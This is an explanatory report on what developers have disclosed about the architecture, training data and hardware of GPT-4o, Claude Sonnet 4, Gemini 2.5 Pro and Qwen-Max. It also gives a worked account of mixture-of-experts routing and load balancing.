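# GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max: what is publicly known of their architecture and training

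## The four models and the terms needed to describe them

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max are large language models, which are programs that take in text (and in some cases images, sound or video) and produce an answer one small piece at a time. Their developers are, in order, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China. In 2025 each model was its developer's flagship or one of its most widely used systems, but newer models have since overtaken all four.

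They are also closed models, meaning that customers can use them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its network. None of the four developers has published its model's network or a full technical description of it, so public knowledge of these systems is incomplete, and some of it is much more certain than the rest.

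### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, or a piece of an image or sound in the same numerical form. A common English word is often one token, while a rare one is split into several. Developers set prices per token and also measure a model's context length, or context window, in tokens. This is how much material the model can handle at once.

How much video fits in a model's context window depends on how many tokens each frame takes. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, gives the size of a frame as 258 tokens, or 66 in a lower-token setting. At one frame a second, an hour of silent video takes about 929,000 tokens at the higher rate and about 238,000 at the lower one. The context window is about a million tokens. The report describes three-hour videos, while *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google's reference page for its cloud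 customers, lists a limit of roughly one hour without sound for the same model. The different token rates probably explain the gap.

The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes their vectors in those proportions. A second step, the feed-forward network, then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models that generate text this way are called "autoregressive", and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses this term for GPT-4o.

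Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, mostly the entries of the matrices that multiply those vectors. People often use the parameter count as a rough measure of a model's size. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two such counts, total and active, because each token passes through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token, and they are a small part of the total.

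Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model sees a very large dataset and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the standard form, training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. A model trained only on this objective can continue a text well, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

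Post-training covers everything after pre-training that shapes how the model answers. *Gemini 2.5* lists three stages, which are common across the industry. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers. In reward modelling, a separate model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the main model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some scores can instead come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

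A reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer. Google calls this "thinking" and Anthropic calls it "extended thinking".

Most outside research on closed models goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the output. The customer specifies a model in each request, often a snapshot, which is a dated version with a fixed name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Customers pay by the token. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 4.5 cents. Customers can see the input, the output, the bill and the response time, but not the weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

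### The models and their names

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as the successor to GPT-4 Turbo. The "o" stands for "omni", as OpenAI wanted a single fast model for text, images and speech. OpenAI reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, did significantly better on text in other languages, and cost half as much through the API. It could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, close to human response time in conversation. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

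People use the name GPT-4o for more than one model. OpenAI's system card describes a single neural network that processes all inputs and outputs, but the company also sells audio and real-time versions under their own API names. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that ChatGPT's voice and image features use "a similar base model" to GPT-4o but are each "ultimately a different model" from the text version. A finding about the voice product therefore may not apply to the text model.

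Claude Sonnet 4 came out on 22 May 2025 alongside the larger Claude Opus 4. Sonnet was then the middle of Anthropic's three tiers, above the small Haiku models and below Opus. Anthropic presented Sonnet 4 as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 3.7 that balanced performance and cost, with programming as its main strength, but said it did not match Opus 4 in most domains. It cost a fifth as much as Opus 4 and was also available to free users. Both models could answer almost immediately or use extended thinking first.

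Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top model in Google's range, above the faster and cheaper Flash models. The Gemini Team describes it as a thinking model for reasoning, code, long documents and video. Google released an experimental version on 25 March 2025, a preview for paying customers on 4 April, revised previews on 6 May and 5 June, and the stable version on 17 June. When the May preview appeared, Google redirected the earlier preview's name to it, so tests run under that name a week apart may have used different models. In this report, "Gemini 2.5 Pro" means the stable version unless stated otherwise.

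Qwen-Max is harder to identify because it is a product name that has covered successive models. Alibaba uses "Qwen" for its whole family of language models and "Max" for the largest commercial tier. The Max model was Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, and Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The company has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models but not of these two. If a results table lists only "Qwen-Max", without a date or snapshot, readers cannot tell which model was tested. From here on, "Qwen-Max" refers to both 2025 models, and the full version name appears when a statement applies to only one.

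### What each model takes in and produces

For each model, the table gives the input and output types its developer described, the context length and the knowledge cutoff. The cutoff is the date when the training data ends, so a model should know little about later events unless it can search the web or the user supplies the information.

| Model | Input | Output | Context length (tokens) | Knowledge cutoff |
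|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio | 128,000 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text, images | Text | 200,000 | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | Text; audio in preview only | 1,048,576 | January 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Text | Text | 32,768 | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-Max | Text | Text | 262,144 | Not disclosed |

The GPT-4o row in the table follows OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's full range of capabilities. Customers never had all of them under one API name. The October 2023 date applies to the model's text and voice capabilities as OpenAI described them in August 2024. The context length given for Claude Sonnet 4 is the standard one; Anthropic later offered a million-token window in beta.

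The stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted audio recordings of up to about 8.4 hours, but it never produced audio, and Google lists text as its only output. *Gemini 2.5* marks audio output as limited to experimental or preview use. The speech came from a separate model, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-tts", which Google released on 20 May 2025 and which could generate speech in one or two voices.

Both Qwen-Max models accepted and produced only text. Alibaba had separate models for reading images (the Qwen-VL line), generating images (Qwen-Image) and handling sound (Qwen-Omni). An image or voice feature in one of Alibaba's apps is therefore not evidence about Qwen-Max.

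### Availability in December 2026

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own services on 15 June 2026, after giving notice on 14 April, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests that name the model now return an error. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages set their own schedules, so the dates there can differ. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

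OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could keep using it in custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April. GPT-4o is still available through the API. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text snapshots, dated 6 August and 20 November 2024, on 14 January 2027, along with any versions customers have fine-tuned from them. The audio and real-time versions are due to follow on 20 January. A few speech-to-text models with "gpt-4o" in their names will remain available until 26 February 2027.

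On 18 September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, but stated that the models were "not deprecated". Releasebot, a service that republishes software companies' announcements, reproduces a notice of 2 November in its *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. In that notice, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and arranged for all requests to "gemini-2.5-pro" to go to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 December. Google's cloud platform, a separate sales channel, had listed 16 October 2026 as the model's retirement date there.

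A third-party catalogue entry, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes the 1 December change as a shutdown. The model was shut down, but its name still works. A request to "gemini-2.5-pro" today may get a normal-looking answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's price. Some older requests will fail because the two models accept different settings. The redirect is arguably worse than Anthropic's error message for anyone trying to repeat an old experiment, since an error makes it obvious that the model is gone.

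It is unclear whether Alibaba still offers Qwen2.5-Max or Qwen3-Max as they stood in 2025. Alibaba can keep the product name Qwen-Max after replacing the model behind it, so a working service with that name would not show that either model is still available in that form.

### Kinds of evidence

Precise-looking parameter counts for closed models circulate widely, often with no document or measurement behind them. Repetition does not make such a figure more likely to be true. The evidence that does bear on how these four models work is of six kinds:

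- Developers' documents include technical reports, launch announcements and system cards, which mostly concern safety tests. They are the most direct source on how a company built its model, but they cover only what the company chose to disclose, and outsiders can rarely check them.
- Related open-weight models let researchers examine a design down to the individual parameter. A closed model from the same company may share that design, though the resemblance is an inference until the developer confirms it.
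- In controlled experiments, researchers train or run models that differ in one respect and compare the results. This is the best way to learn what a technique does. It cannot establish that a particular company used it.
- Outside measurements use what an API customer can observe, such as speed, price and token counts. They can make some guesses about a model's size or design implausible, but usually several explanations fit the same numbers.
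- Audits and court records can bring out material that a company would not have volunteered, sometimes under oath. They tend to be narrow, because they follow the questions of a regulator or a lawsuit.
- Benchmarks measure how well a model performs on a fixed set of tasks. They say little about how the developer achieved the score, and contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can inflate it.

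## What the developers' own documents say about architecture, data and hardware

All four developers have published some information about how they built these models. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote system cards, Google wrote a technical report on its whole Gemini 2.X family, and Alibaba published short launch announcements for Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Even the long documents contain little about engineering. Anthropic's card, for example, runs to more than 120 pages but covers the training data in about one page.

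### GPT-4o

OpenAI's main statement about GPT-4o's design is that it trained the model "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", with one neural network handling every input and output. In end-to-end training, an error in the output leads to small corrections throughout the network, including the parts that first process sound or images. The alternative is a chain of separate models, where one turns speech into text, another writes a reply and a third reads the reply aloud. The middle model never receives the speaker's tone of voice, because the first model passes on only the words.

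The statement does not rule out a special component for images, because a network with one can still count as a single network if all its parts train together. The model could also be either a mixture-of-experts model or a dense one, in which every token passes through all the parameters. OpenAI's account of the model includes no parameter count, number of layers, number of training tokens, amount of computation or type of chip.

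Outside safety testers worked with unfinished versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. The first version accepted and produced text and audio. The next also accepted images, and the one after that could also produce them. OpenAI may have added these abilities as training went on, or it may have switched them on for the testers one at a time.

OpenAI says more about data, though only in categories. The public data came mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls. The non-public data came from partnerships that gave OpenAI access to material such as paywalled content, archives and metadata. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, is the only partner it names. OpenAI singles out three components as important to the model's abilities: web pages, code and mathematics, and multimodal data (images, audio and video). It gives no amounts or proportions for these. It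 says that code and mathematics help the model develop "robust reasoning skills", but reports no experiment measuring the effect.

OpenAI also lists what it removed from the data. It used its own moderation software to filter out child sexual abuse material, hateful content and information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It took explicit material out of the image-generation data and reduced the amount of personal information. After releasing its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI piloted a scheme that let people opt their images out of training. It computed a fingerprint of each of these images and deleted every match from the dataset. The company considers such filtering an extra layer of defence and says that most of its effective safety work happens after pre-training.

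### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together and has no section on architecture. Anthropic introduces them as "hybrid reasoning large language models", where "hybrid" refers to the choice between a quick answer and extended thinking, not to the network's architecture. Sonnet 4 is very probably a transformer, but this is a guess based on how nearly all large language models of its time were built. Whether it is a mixture-of-experts model is less certain, and Anthropic's description gives no indication either way.

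The list of data sources is more specific than OpenAI's in some respects. Anthropic trained the models on:

- publicly available information on the internet as of March 2025
- non-public data from third parties
- data from labelling services and paid contractors
- data from Claude users who had opted in
- data that Anthropic generated itself

Anthropic then cleaned the data, for example by removing duplicates and sorting it with classifiers. As with GPT-4o, no amounts are given, and the card does not name the third parties in this list.

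The entry for users marks a change in practice. Anthropic (2026) states in its Transparency Hub, a web page with a summary of each Claude model, that it did not train Claude Sonnet 3.7 on any prompts or outputs from users. That model was released three months before Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also says the web crawler it uses to collect public pages follows "industry-standard practices" for robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. It says the crawler does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated programs out), and that site owners can identify it when it visits. These commitments do not cover how the third parties on the list obtained their data, for which Anthropic gives only a general assurance that it conducts "diligence" on its training data.

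The Claude Sonnet 4 entry in Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and three software tools: PyTorch, JAX and Triton. Programmers mostly use Triton to write code for graphics processors (GPUs), and JAX, which comes from Google, is a common choice for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. This suggests that Anthropic used more than one kind of chip, but the entry names none. The same list appears in the entries for several other models, from Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to Sonnet 4.6 a year later, so it looks more like a description of the company's general set-up than a record of how it trained Sonnet 4.

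The hub's entry for Claude 4 has a row headed "Model architecture and Training Methodology", but it describes only the training. Anthropic says there that it pre-trained the models on "large, diverse datasets", and names some post-training techniques. In the system card's section on carbon footprint, Anthropic says that outside experts analyse the company's total emissions each year, but it gives no figure for Sonnet 4. Such a figure might have allowed a rough estimate of the computation used to train the model.

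According to the hub, the models' training data ends in March 2025, but Anthropic gives January 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which their knowledge is most extensive. The gap makes sense because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards, so a dataset collected in March would contain relatively little about February.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* states that the Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixture-of-experts transformers ("sparse" means that only a small share of the parameters is active for each token). Google says it uses this design because it separates a model's total capacity from the computation needed to process each token, so a developer can add parameters without a proportional increase in computation for every answer. The models also have "native multimodal support" for text, vision and audio inputs. The report's account of the architecture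 and training does not give the number of parameters, experts or layers.

The pre-training data consisted of public web documents, code, images, audio and video, but Google does not say how many tokens it contained. For the 2.5 models, Google increased the amount and variety of code from both software repositories and the web, and its audio data covered more than 200 languages. It also introduced new methods of filtering and removing duplicates but does not describe them. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google says almost nothing in this passage about who supplied the data.

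Google gives much more detail about hardware. It trained the models on several pods, or groups, of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, spread over more than one data centre, so it used at least 17,920 chips. The total computation cannot be worked out from this, because Google does not give the exact number of pods or how long the training took.

The pods worked by synchronous data parallelism. Each pod holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the training examples. From its share, pod $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. The system then averages the gradients from all $N$ pods:

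$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Every copy makes the same update based on $g$, so the copies stay identical. No pod can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so a single broken machine can hold up tens of thousands of chips.

At this scale, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. In earlier systems, each interruption could mean waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines. Google's new system drops the affected slice of chips and continues at about 97% of full speed while the slice recovers, losing tens of seconds per interruption.

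Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. The mistake then spreads through the average to every copy of the model. Google's system immediately replays any step with suspicious measurements. A healthy chip should produce exactly the same result from the same inputs, so engineers can find the faulty one by comparing checksums (short codes computed from each chip's intermediate results). The system replayed about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those replays involved real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays, of which 15 would involve real faults and 235 would be false alarms. A replay takes little time compared with the many hours that finding a faulty machine could take in earlier training runs.

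The chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. About half of the remaining time went to reconfiguring the system after failures, and the other half to rare cases in which automatic recovery failed. Around 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks that engineers ordered while debugging the model. If all steps took equally long, the other computed steps took up about 89% of the run's time.

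The 93.4% is a share of time, and a chip can be busy the whole time while using well under half of its arithmetic capacity. Google attributes the figures to "this run" without naming the model, so it is unclear whether they describe the training of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How the smaller Gemini models learn from a larger one

Google trains the Gemini 2.5 models of "Flash size and below" by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The weather tomorrow will be cold", training raises the probability of "cold" at the expense of all other tokens. A teacher might give "sunny" 40%, "cold" 20% and "wet" 15%. The student gets much more information from the same sentence by learning from these probabilities, because they show which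 continuations were reasonable and how likely each one was.

Google does not print its formula, but the standard training objective for one position in the text is:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_{v \in V} q(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, and $q(v)$ and $p(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$. The loss is smallest when the two distributions match. Ordinary pre-training is the special case in which $q$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

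A developer may want to run the teacher once and save its predictions for later use, but storing them is difficult because a full prediction contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the predictions for a trillion tokens of text would fill 500 petabytes, or 500,000 one-terabyte drives. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Google's figures.) Most of that space would hold probabilities very close to zero.

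Google therefore saves a "k-sparse" approximation, which keeps only $k$ entries from each prediction. If $k$ were 64, and each entry took six bytes for the token's number and its probability, the same trillion predictions would fit in 384 terabytes. Google says the method still multiplies the storage and data traffic of training by a factor of $k$ compared with plain text, but that the gain in quality justifies the increase. It gives neither the value of $k$ nor the rule for choosing the entries. Keeping the $k$ most likely tokens is the natural choice, since they usually carry most of the probability, but a developer could also draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

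Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than Flash, so the statement about distillation does not cover it. Google does not name the teacher model. Pro is the obvious candidate, but the teacher could have been a model Google never released.

### Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max

Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 as a large-scale mixture-of-experts model, pre-trained on more than 20 trillion tokens and then trained further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The announcement includes little else about how the team built the model, and omits its parameter count, number of experts, data sources and hardware. The team remarks that many critical details about training very large models became public only with the release of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company.

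SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the same sentence on 29 January, and Liu repeated its contents in an article for Alizila, Alibaba's news site. Both repeat a single statement, so they help confirm its wording but don't make it more reliable. The Decoder compared Alibaba's figure with those for DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which each used about 15 trillion tokens. Alibaba's figure was at least a third higher.

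Weights & Biases' *Qwen2.5-Max*, a web article created on 28 January 2025, gives another figure for the model, "an impressive 325 billion parameters". Qwen's announcement does not include that figure and so provides no grounds for attributing it to Alibaba.

Alibaba disclosed more about the next model, Qwen3-Max. *Qwen3-Max*, Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 announcement, reports that the model has over 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The model follows the design of the Qwen3 series, whose smaller members have published weights, and uses a "global-batch load balancing loss". This loss penalises the router for sending too many tokens to a few experts, with the balance measured over a whole training batch instead of small portions of it.

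The most important missing number is the active parameter count. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for pre-training at about

$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. For Qwen3-Max, $D$ is 36 trillion. With 20 billion active parameters, $C$ would be about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$, and with 100 billion it would be five times as much. Both values are possible for a model with a trillion parameters in total, so the figures that Alibaba chose to publish leave the cost of training (and of answering a question) quite uncertain.

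The announcement gives two training efficiency figures relative to Qwen2.5-Max, but Alibaba does not publish the baseline for either. Model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into training the model, rose by 30%, which would take a starting value of 30% to 39%. The time lost to hardware failures fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The announcement does not name the chips.

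Alibaba says a method called ChunkFlow tripled training speed on long texts compared with a standard technique and let it train Qwen3-Max with a context length of a million tokens. The context window available to customers was about a quarter of that length.

Alibaba also reports that training had no sudden jumps in the loss and never had to be rolled back to an earlier point, and it credits Qwen3's mixture-of-experts design. Google's Gemini report, however, describes instability as a known problem of both large transformers and sparse mixture-of-experts models. Both statements can be true if Qwen3's version of the design is unusually stable. To show that the design was the cause, Alibaba would have to train a comparable model without it, and the announcement contains no such comparison.

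### The documents compared

The table brings together what the developers have stated about each model. A dash means that none of the documents above gives the information.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One network for text, vision and audio | – | Sparse MoE transformer | MoE | MoE, following Qwen3 |
| Total parameters | – | – | – | – | Over 1 trillion |
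| Active parameters | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pre-training tokens | – | – | – | Over 20 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Data | Web, standard datasets, partners' data; code, images, audio, video | Web, third parties, contractors, opted-in users, Anthropic's own data | Web documents, code, images, audio, video | – | – |
| Hardware | – | Two cloud providers, no chips named | Several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips | – | – |

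Alibaba gives the main figures for scale but doesn't say where its text came from. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly describe their data sources but give few figures for scale. Only Google describes its training hardware in any detail, and that hardware is its own product. Google and Alibaba say that Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Qwen-Max models use a mixture-of-experts architecture. Whether GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also use one is an open question.

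Token counts are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens in different ways. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens may hold more or less text than 36 trillion of another company's. A count can also include the same document several times, and Alibaba does not say whether its count does.

### How much these statements are worth

The developers know the facts about their own models, and an outright lie about whether a model uses mixture-of-experts, for example, would be risky because many employees know the truth and a lawsuit could reveal it. It is therefore reasonable to accept plain factual statements such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model or that Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters. Customers still have to take such statements on trust, although they can test some other claims, such as whether a model accepts a 200,000-token document.

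The developers also choose the wording, and some of it is easy to read too much into. "Publicly available" data is data that anyone can reach, whether or not its owners have agreed to its use in training. "Over 1 trillion" could mean 1.01 trillion or 1.8 trillion. The Claude 4 entry in Anthropic's hub lists "audio via text-to-speech" among the outputs. This probably refers to separate software that reads the model's text aloud, but a hurried reader could conclude that Sonnet 4 generates sound.

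The developers' explanations deserve more caution than their descriptions. Google writes that changes to the architecture contributed to better performance, and OpenAI writes that code improves reasoning. These claims may well be right, and the companies may have run experiments that support them. But unless readers can see those experiments, they cannot tell how large the effects were or whether something else caused them.

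Little can be inferred from what the developers leave out. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts or a dense model, as would be expected of a company that had decided to keep the design private. Alibaba's announcements do not mention licensed or user data, but this is no evidence that Alibaba avoided them.

These documents can also contain ordinary errors. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected some evaluation numbers in the Claude 4 system card, more than three months after publishing it. It recorded the change at the front of the document, so anyone citing the card can check which version they have.

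### Documents from 2026

Alibaba now discloses far more about architecture than it did in 2025. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max-tier model with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Qwen's model card lists 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion (about 4%) are active. It also lists 92 layers and 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, of which each token uses 10 chosen by the router and one shared by all tokens. The card still omits the number of training tokens, the data sources and the training hardware. The architecture figures cannot be applied to Qwen3-Max, because Qwen3.8 builds on the later Qwen3.5 design.

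Anthropic, by contrast, has begun to disclose less, at least in its Transparency Hub. The July 2026 entry for Claude Opus 5 still gives the knowledge cutoff and names the cloud providers, which now include Microsoft Azure. The entries for five models released in September and October 2026, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, contain neither. They also describe the data less specifically than the Claude 4 entry does, mentioning "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models but no longer listing labelling services and paid contractors as sources.

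## Mixture-of-experts design in models with published weights

Google and Alibaba have said that their models use mixture-of-experts, but not how many experts each layer has or how many each token uses. These numbers are public for open-weight models, and both OpenAI and Alibaba have released large open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Those models show how the design works and what resources it requires, but they are much weaker evidence about the closed models from the same companies.

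### How a token passes through the experts

In a standard transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer can keep the same attention step, but it replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector gives each expert a score. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores:

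$$s = Wx, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W$ is the router's matrix and $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$. $T$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, $g_i$ is the weight of expert $i$, $E_i(x)$ is that expert's output and $y$ is the layer's output. The weights $g_i$ add up to 1.

This example uses a toy layer with four experts, $k = 2$, and vectors of two numbers. The token's vector is $x = (1, 2)$.

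| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | – | Not computed |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | – | Not computed |

Expert A's score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A and C have the highest scores, so the layer runs these two and skips B and D. Its output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). The model adds this to the token's vector and passes the result, (3.92, 2.54), to the next layer, where another router selects experts.

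OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this way of computing the weights. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common alternative, which is to compute them over all the experts before dropping the low-scoring ones. In the toy layer, A and C would then have weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the output would be slightly smaller.

Recent models tend to have many small experts instead of a few large ones. A layer that picks 1 of 16 experts has 16 possible choices. If the developer splits each expert into eight and the layer picks 8 of the resulting 128, the experts do the same amount of computation per token, but the layer has about 1.4 trillion possible choices.

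### Keeping the experts evenly used

Without a correction, routers usually end up sending most tokens to a small number of experts. An expert improves only when tokens pass through it, so one that gets slightly more tokens early in training improves faster. The router then scores it higher and sends it even more tokens. The other experts take up memory but contribute little.

Uneven use also slows the model down. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert has. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a case, in models with 256 routed experts per layer, where the busiest expert in the worst-balanced layer handled almost seven times its even share of tokens.

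The usual remedy is to add a balancing loss to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gave that expert. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight given to balance. With four experts and one expert per token, $N\sum f_i P_i$ equals 1 if tokens are spread evenly across the experts and 4 if every token goes to the same expert with probability 1. Training can reduce the sum by lowering the probability of experts that already have many tokens. If $\alpha$ is too small, this has no effect, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the model gets worse at predicting text.

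The effect of the balancing loss depends on how much text the system measures the balance over. Most training software measured it separately for each chip's small batch, which may hold only a few sequences. If all of them are computer code, the loss still pushes the router to spread them over every expert, so no expert can specialise in code. Qiu and colleagues, several of them from the Qwen team, measured the balance over the whole training batch instead. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, measuring it over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered the average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 8.17 to 8.04. A model with 15 billion parameters improved from 48.1% to 54.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

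A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two, the researchers measured balance on a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than one chip's share. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the gain came from the variety of the text. Experts also specialized clearly in subjects such as mathematics only in the models with whole-batch balancing. Alibaba says it used this form of balancing, which it calls "global-batch" loss, for Qwen3-Max.

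Another method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Qiu and colleagues found that this also worked much better over the whole batch, with a perplexity of 8.08 against 8.52, though the balancing loss still did slightly better. The choice of method may not matter much. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found that most of the combinations of loss and bias they tried gave similar results, although a large bias step could hurt models with 512 or more experts.

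Even a well-trained router sometimes sends too many tokens to one expert. Some systems cap each expert's load, often at twice an even share of the tokens, and let the excess tokens skip the experts in that layer. "Dropless" systems process every token, and doing so gave a small but consistent improvement in the same study.

### Shared experts

A shared expert processes every token, regardless of which other experts the router selects. It can learn computations that are useful for all tokens, which in theory lets the other experts specialise.

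The evidence on whether shared experts help is mixed. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues replaced routed experts with shared ones while keeping computation fixed. They found that a small shared portion usually gave the lowest loss, and they recommend a single shared expert for large models. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that adding a shared expert left results the same or made them worse. Both groups consider the effect small compared with that of the number of experts.

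Qwen has changed the number of shared experts in its mixture-of-experts models more than once. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-57B-A14B had eight shared experts in each layer alongside 64 routed ones. Qwen3 had none, and Qwen3.8 has one.

### Memory and communication

A mixture-of-experts model needs much less computation than a dense model of the same total size, but no less memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the chips have to hold all of them.

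At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b would take up 234 gigabytes and need three 80-gigabyte GPUs. OpenAI reduced the experts' weights to 4.25 bits per parameter and trained the model further in that form. The experts then take up about 61 gigabytes and everything else about 4, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, recommends in its guide to the far larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B using 24 Nvidia B300 GPUs for the 16-bit version and eight for a 4-bit version.

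When the experts are on different GPUs, each layer has to send token vectors to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and collect the results. The vLLM project measured 2,170 tokens per second per GPU when it split the model's matrices across the GPUs, and up to 4,300 when it kept each expert whole on one GPU and used a faster way of exchanging data. The two set-ups also used different numbers of GPUs, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of communication alone. The results do show that the speed of a service depends heavily on how the operator arranges the model.

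Mixture-of-experts models also take more GPU-hours to train. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 100 comparisons between models matched in size, languages and length of training. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took a median of 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as models with one expert. Studies that compare models at equal computation usually count arithmetic operations, which leaves out these extra hours.

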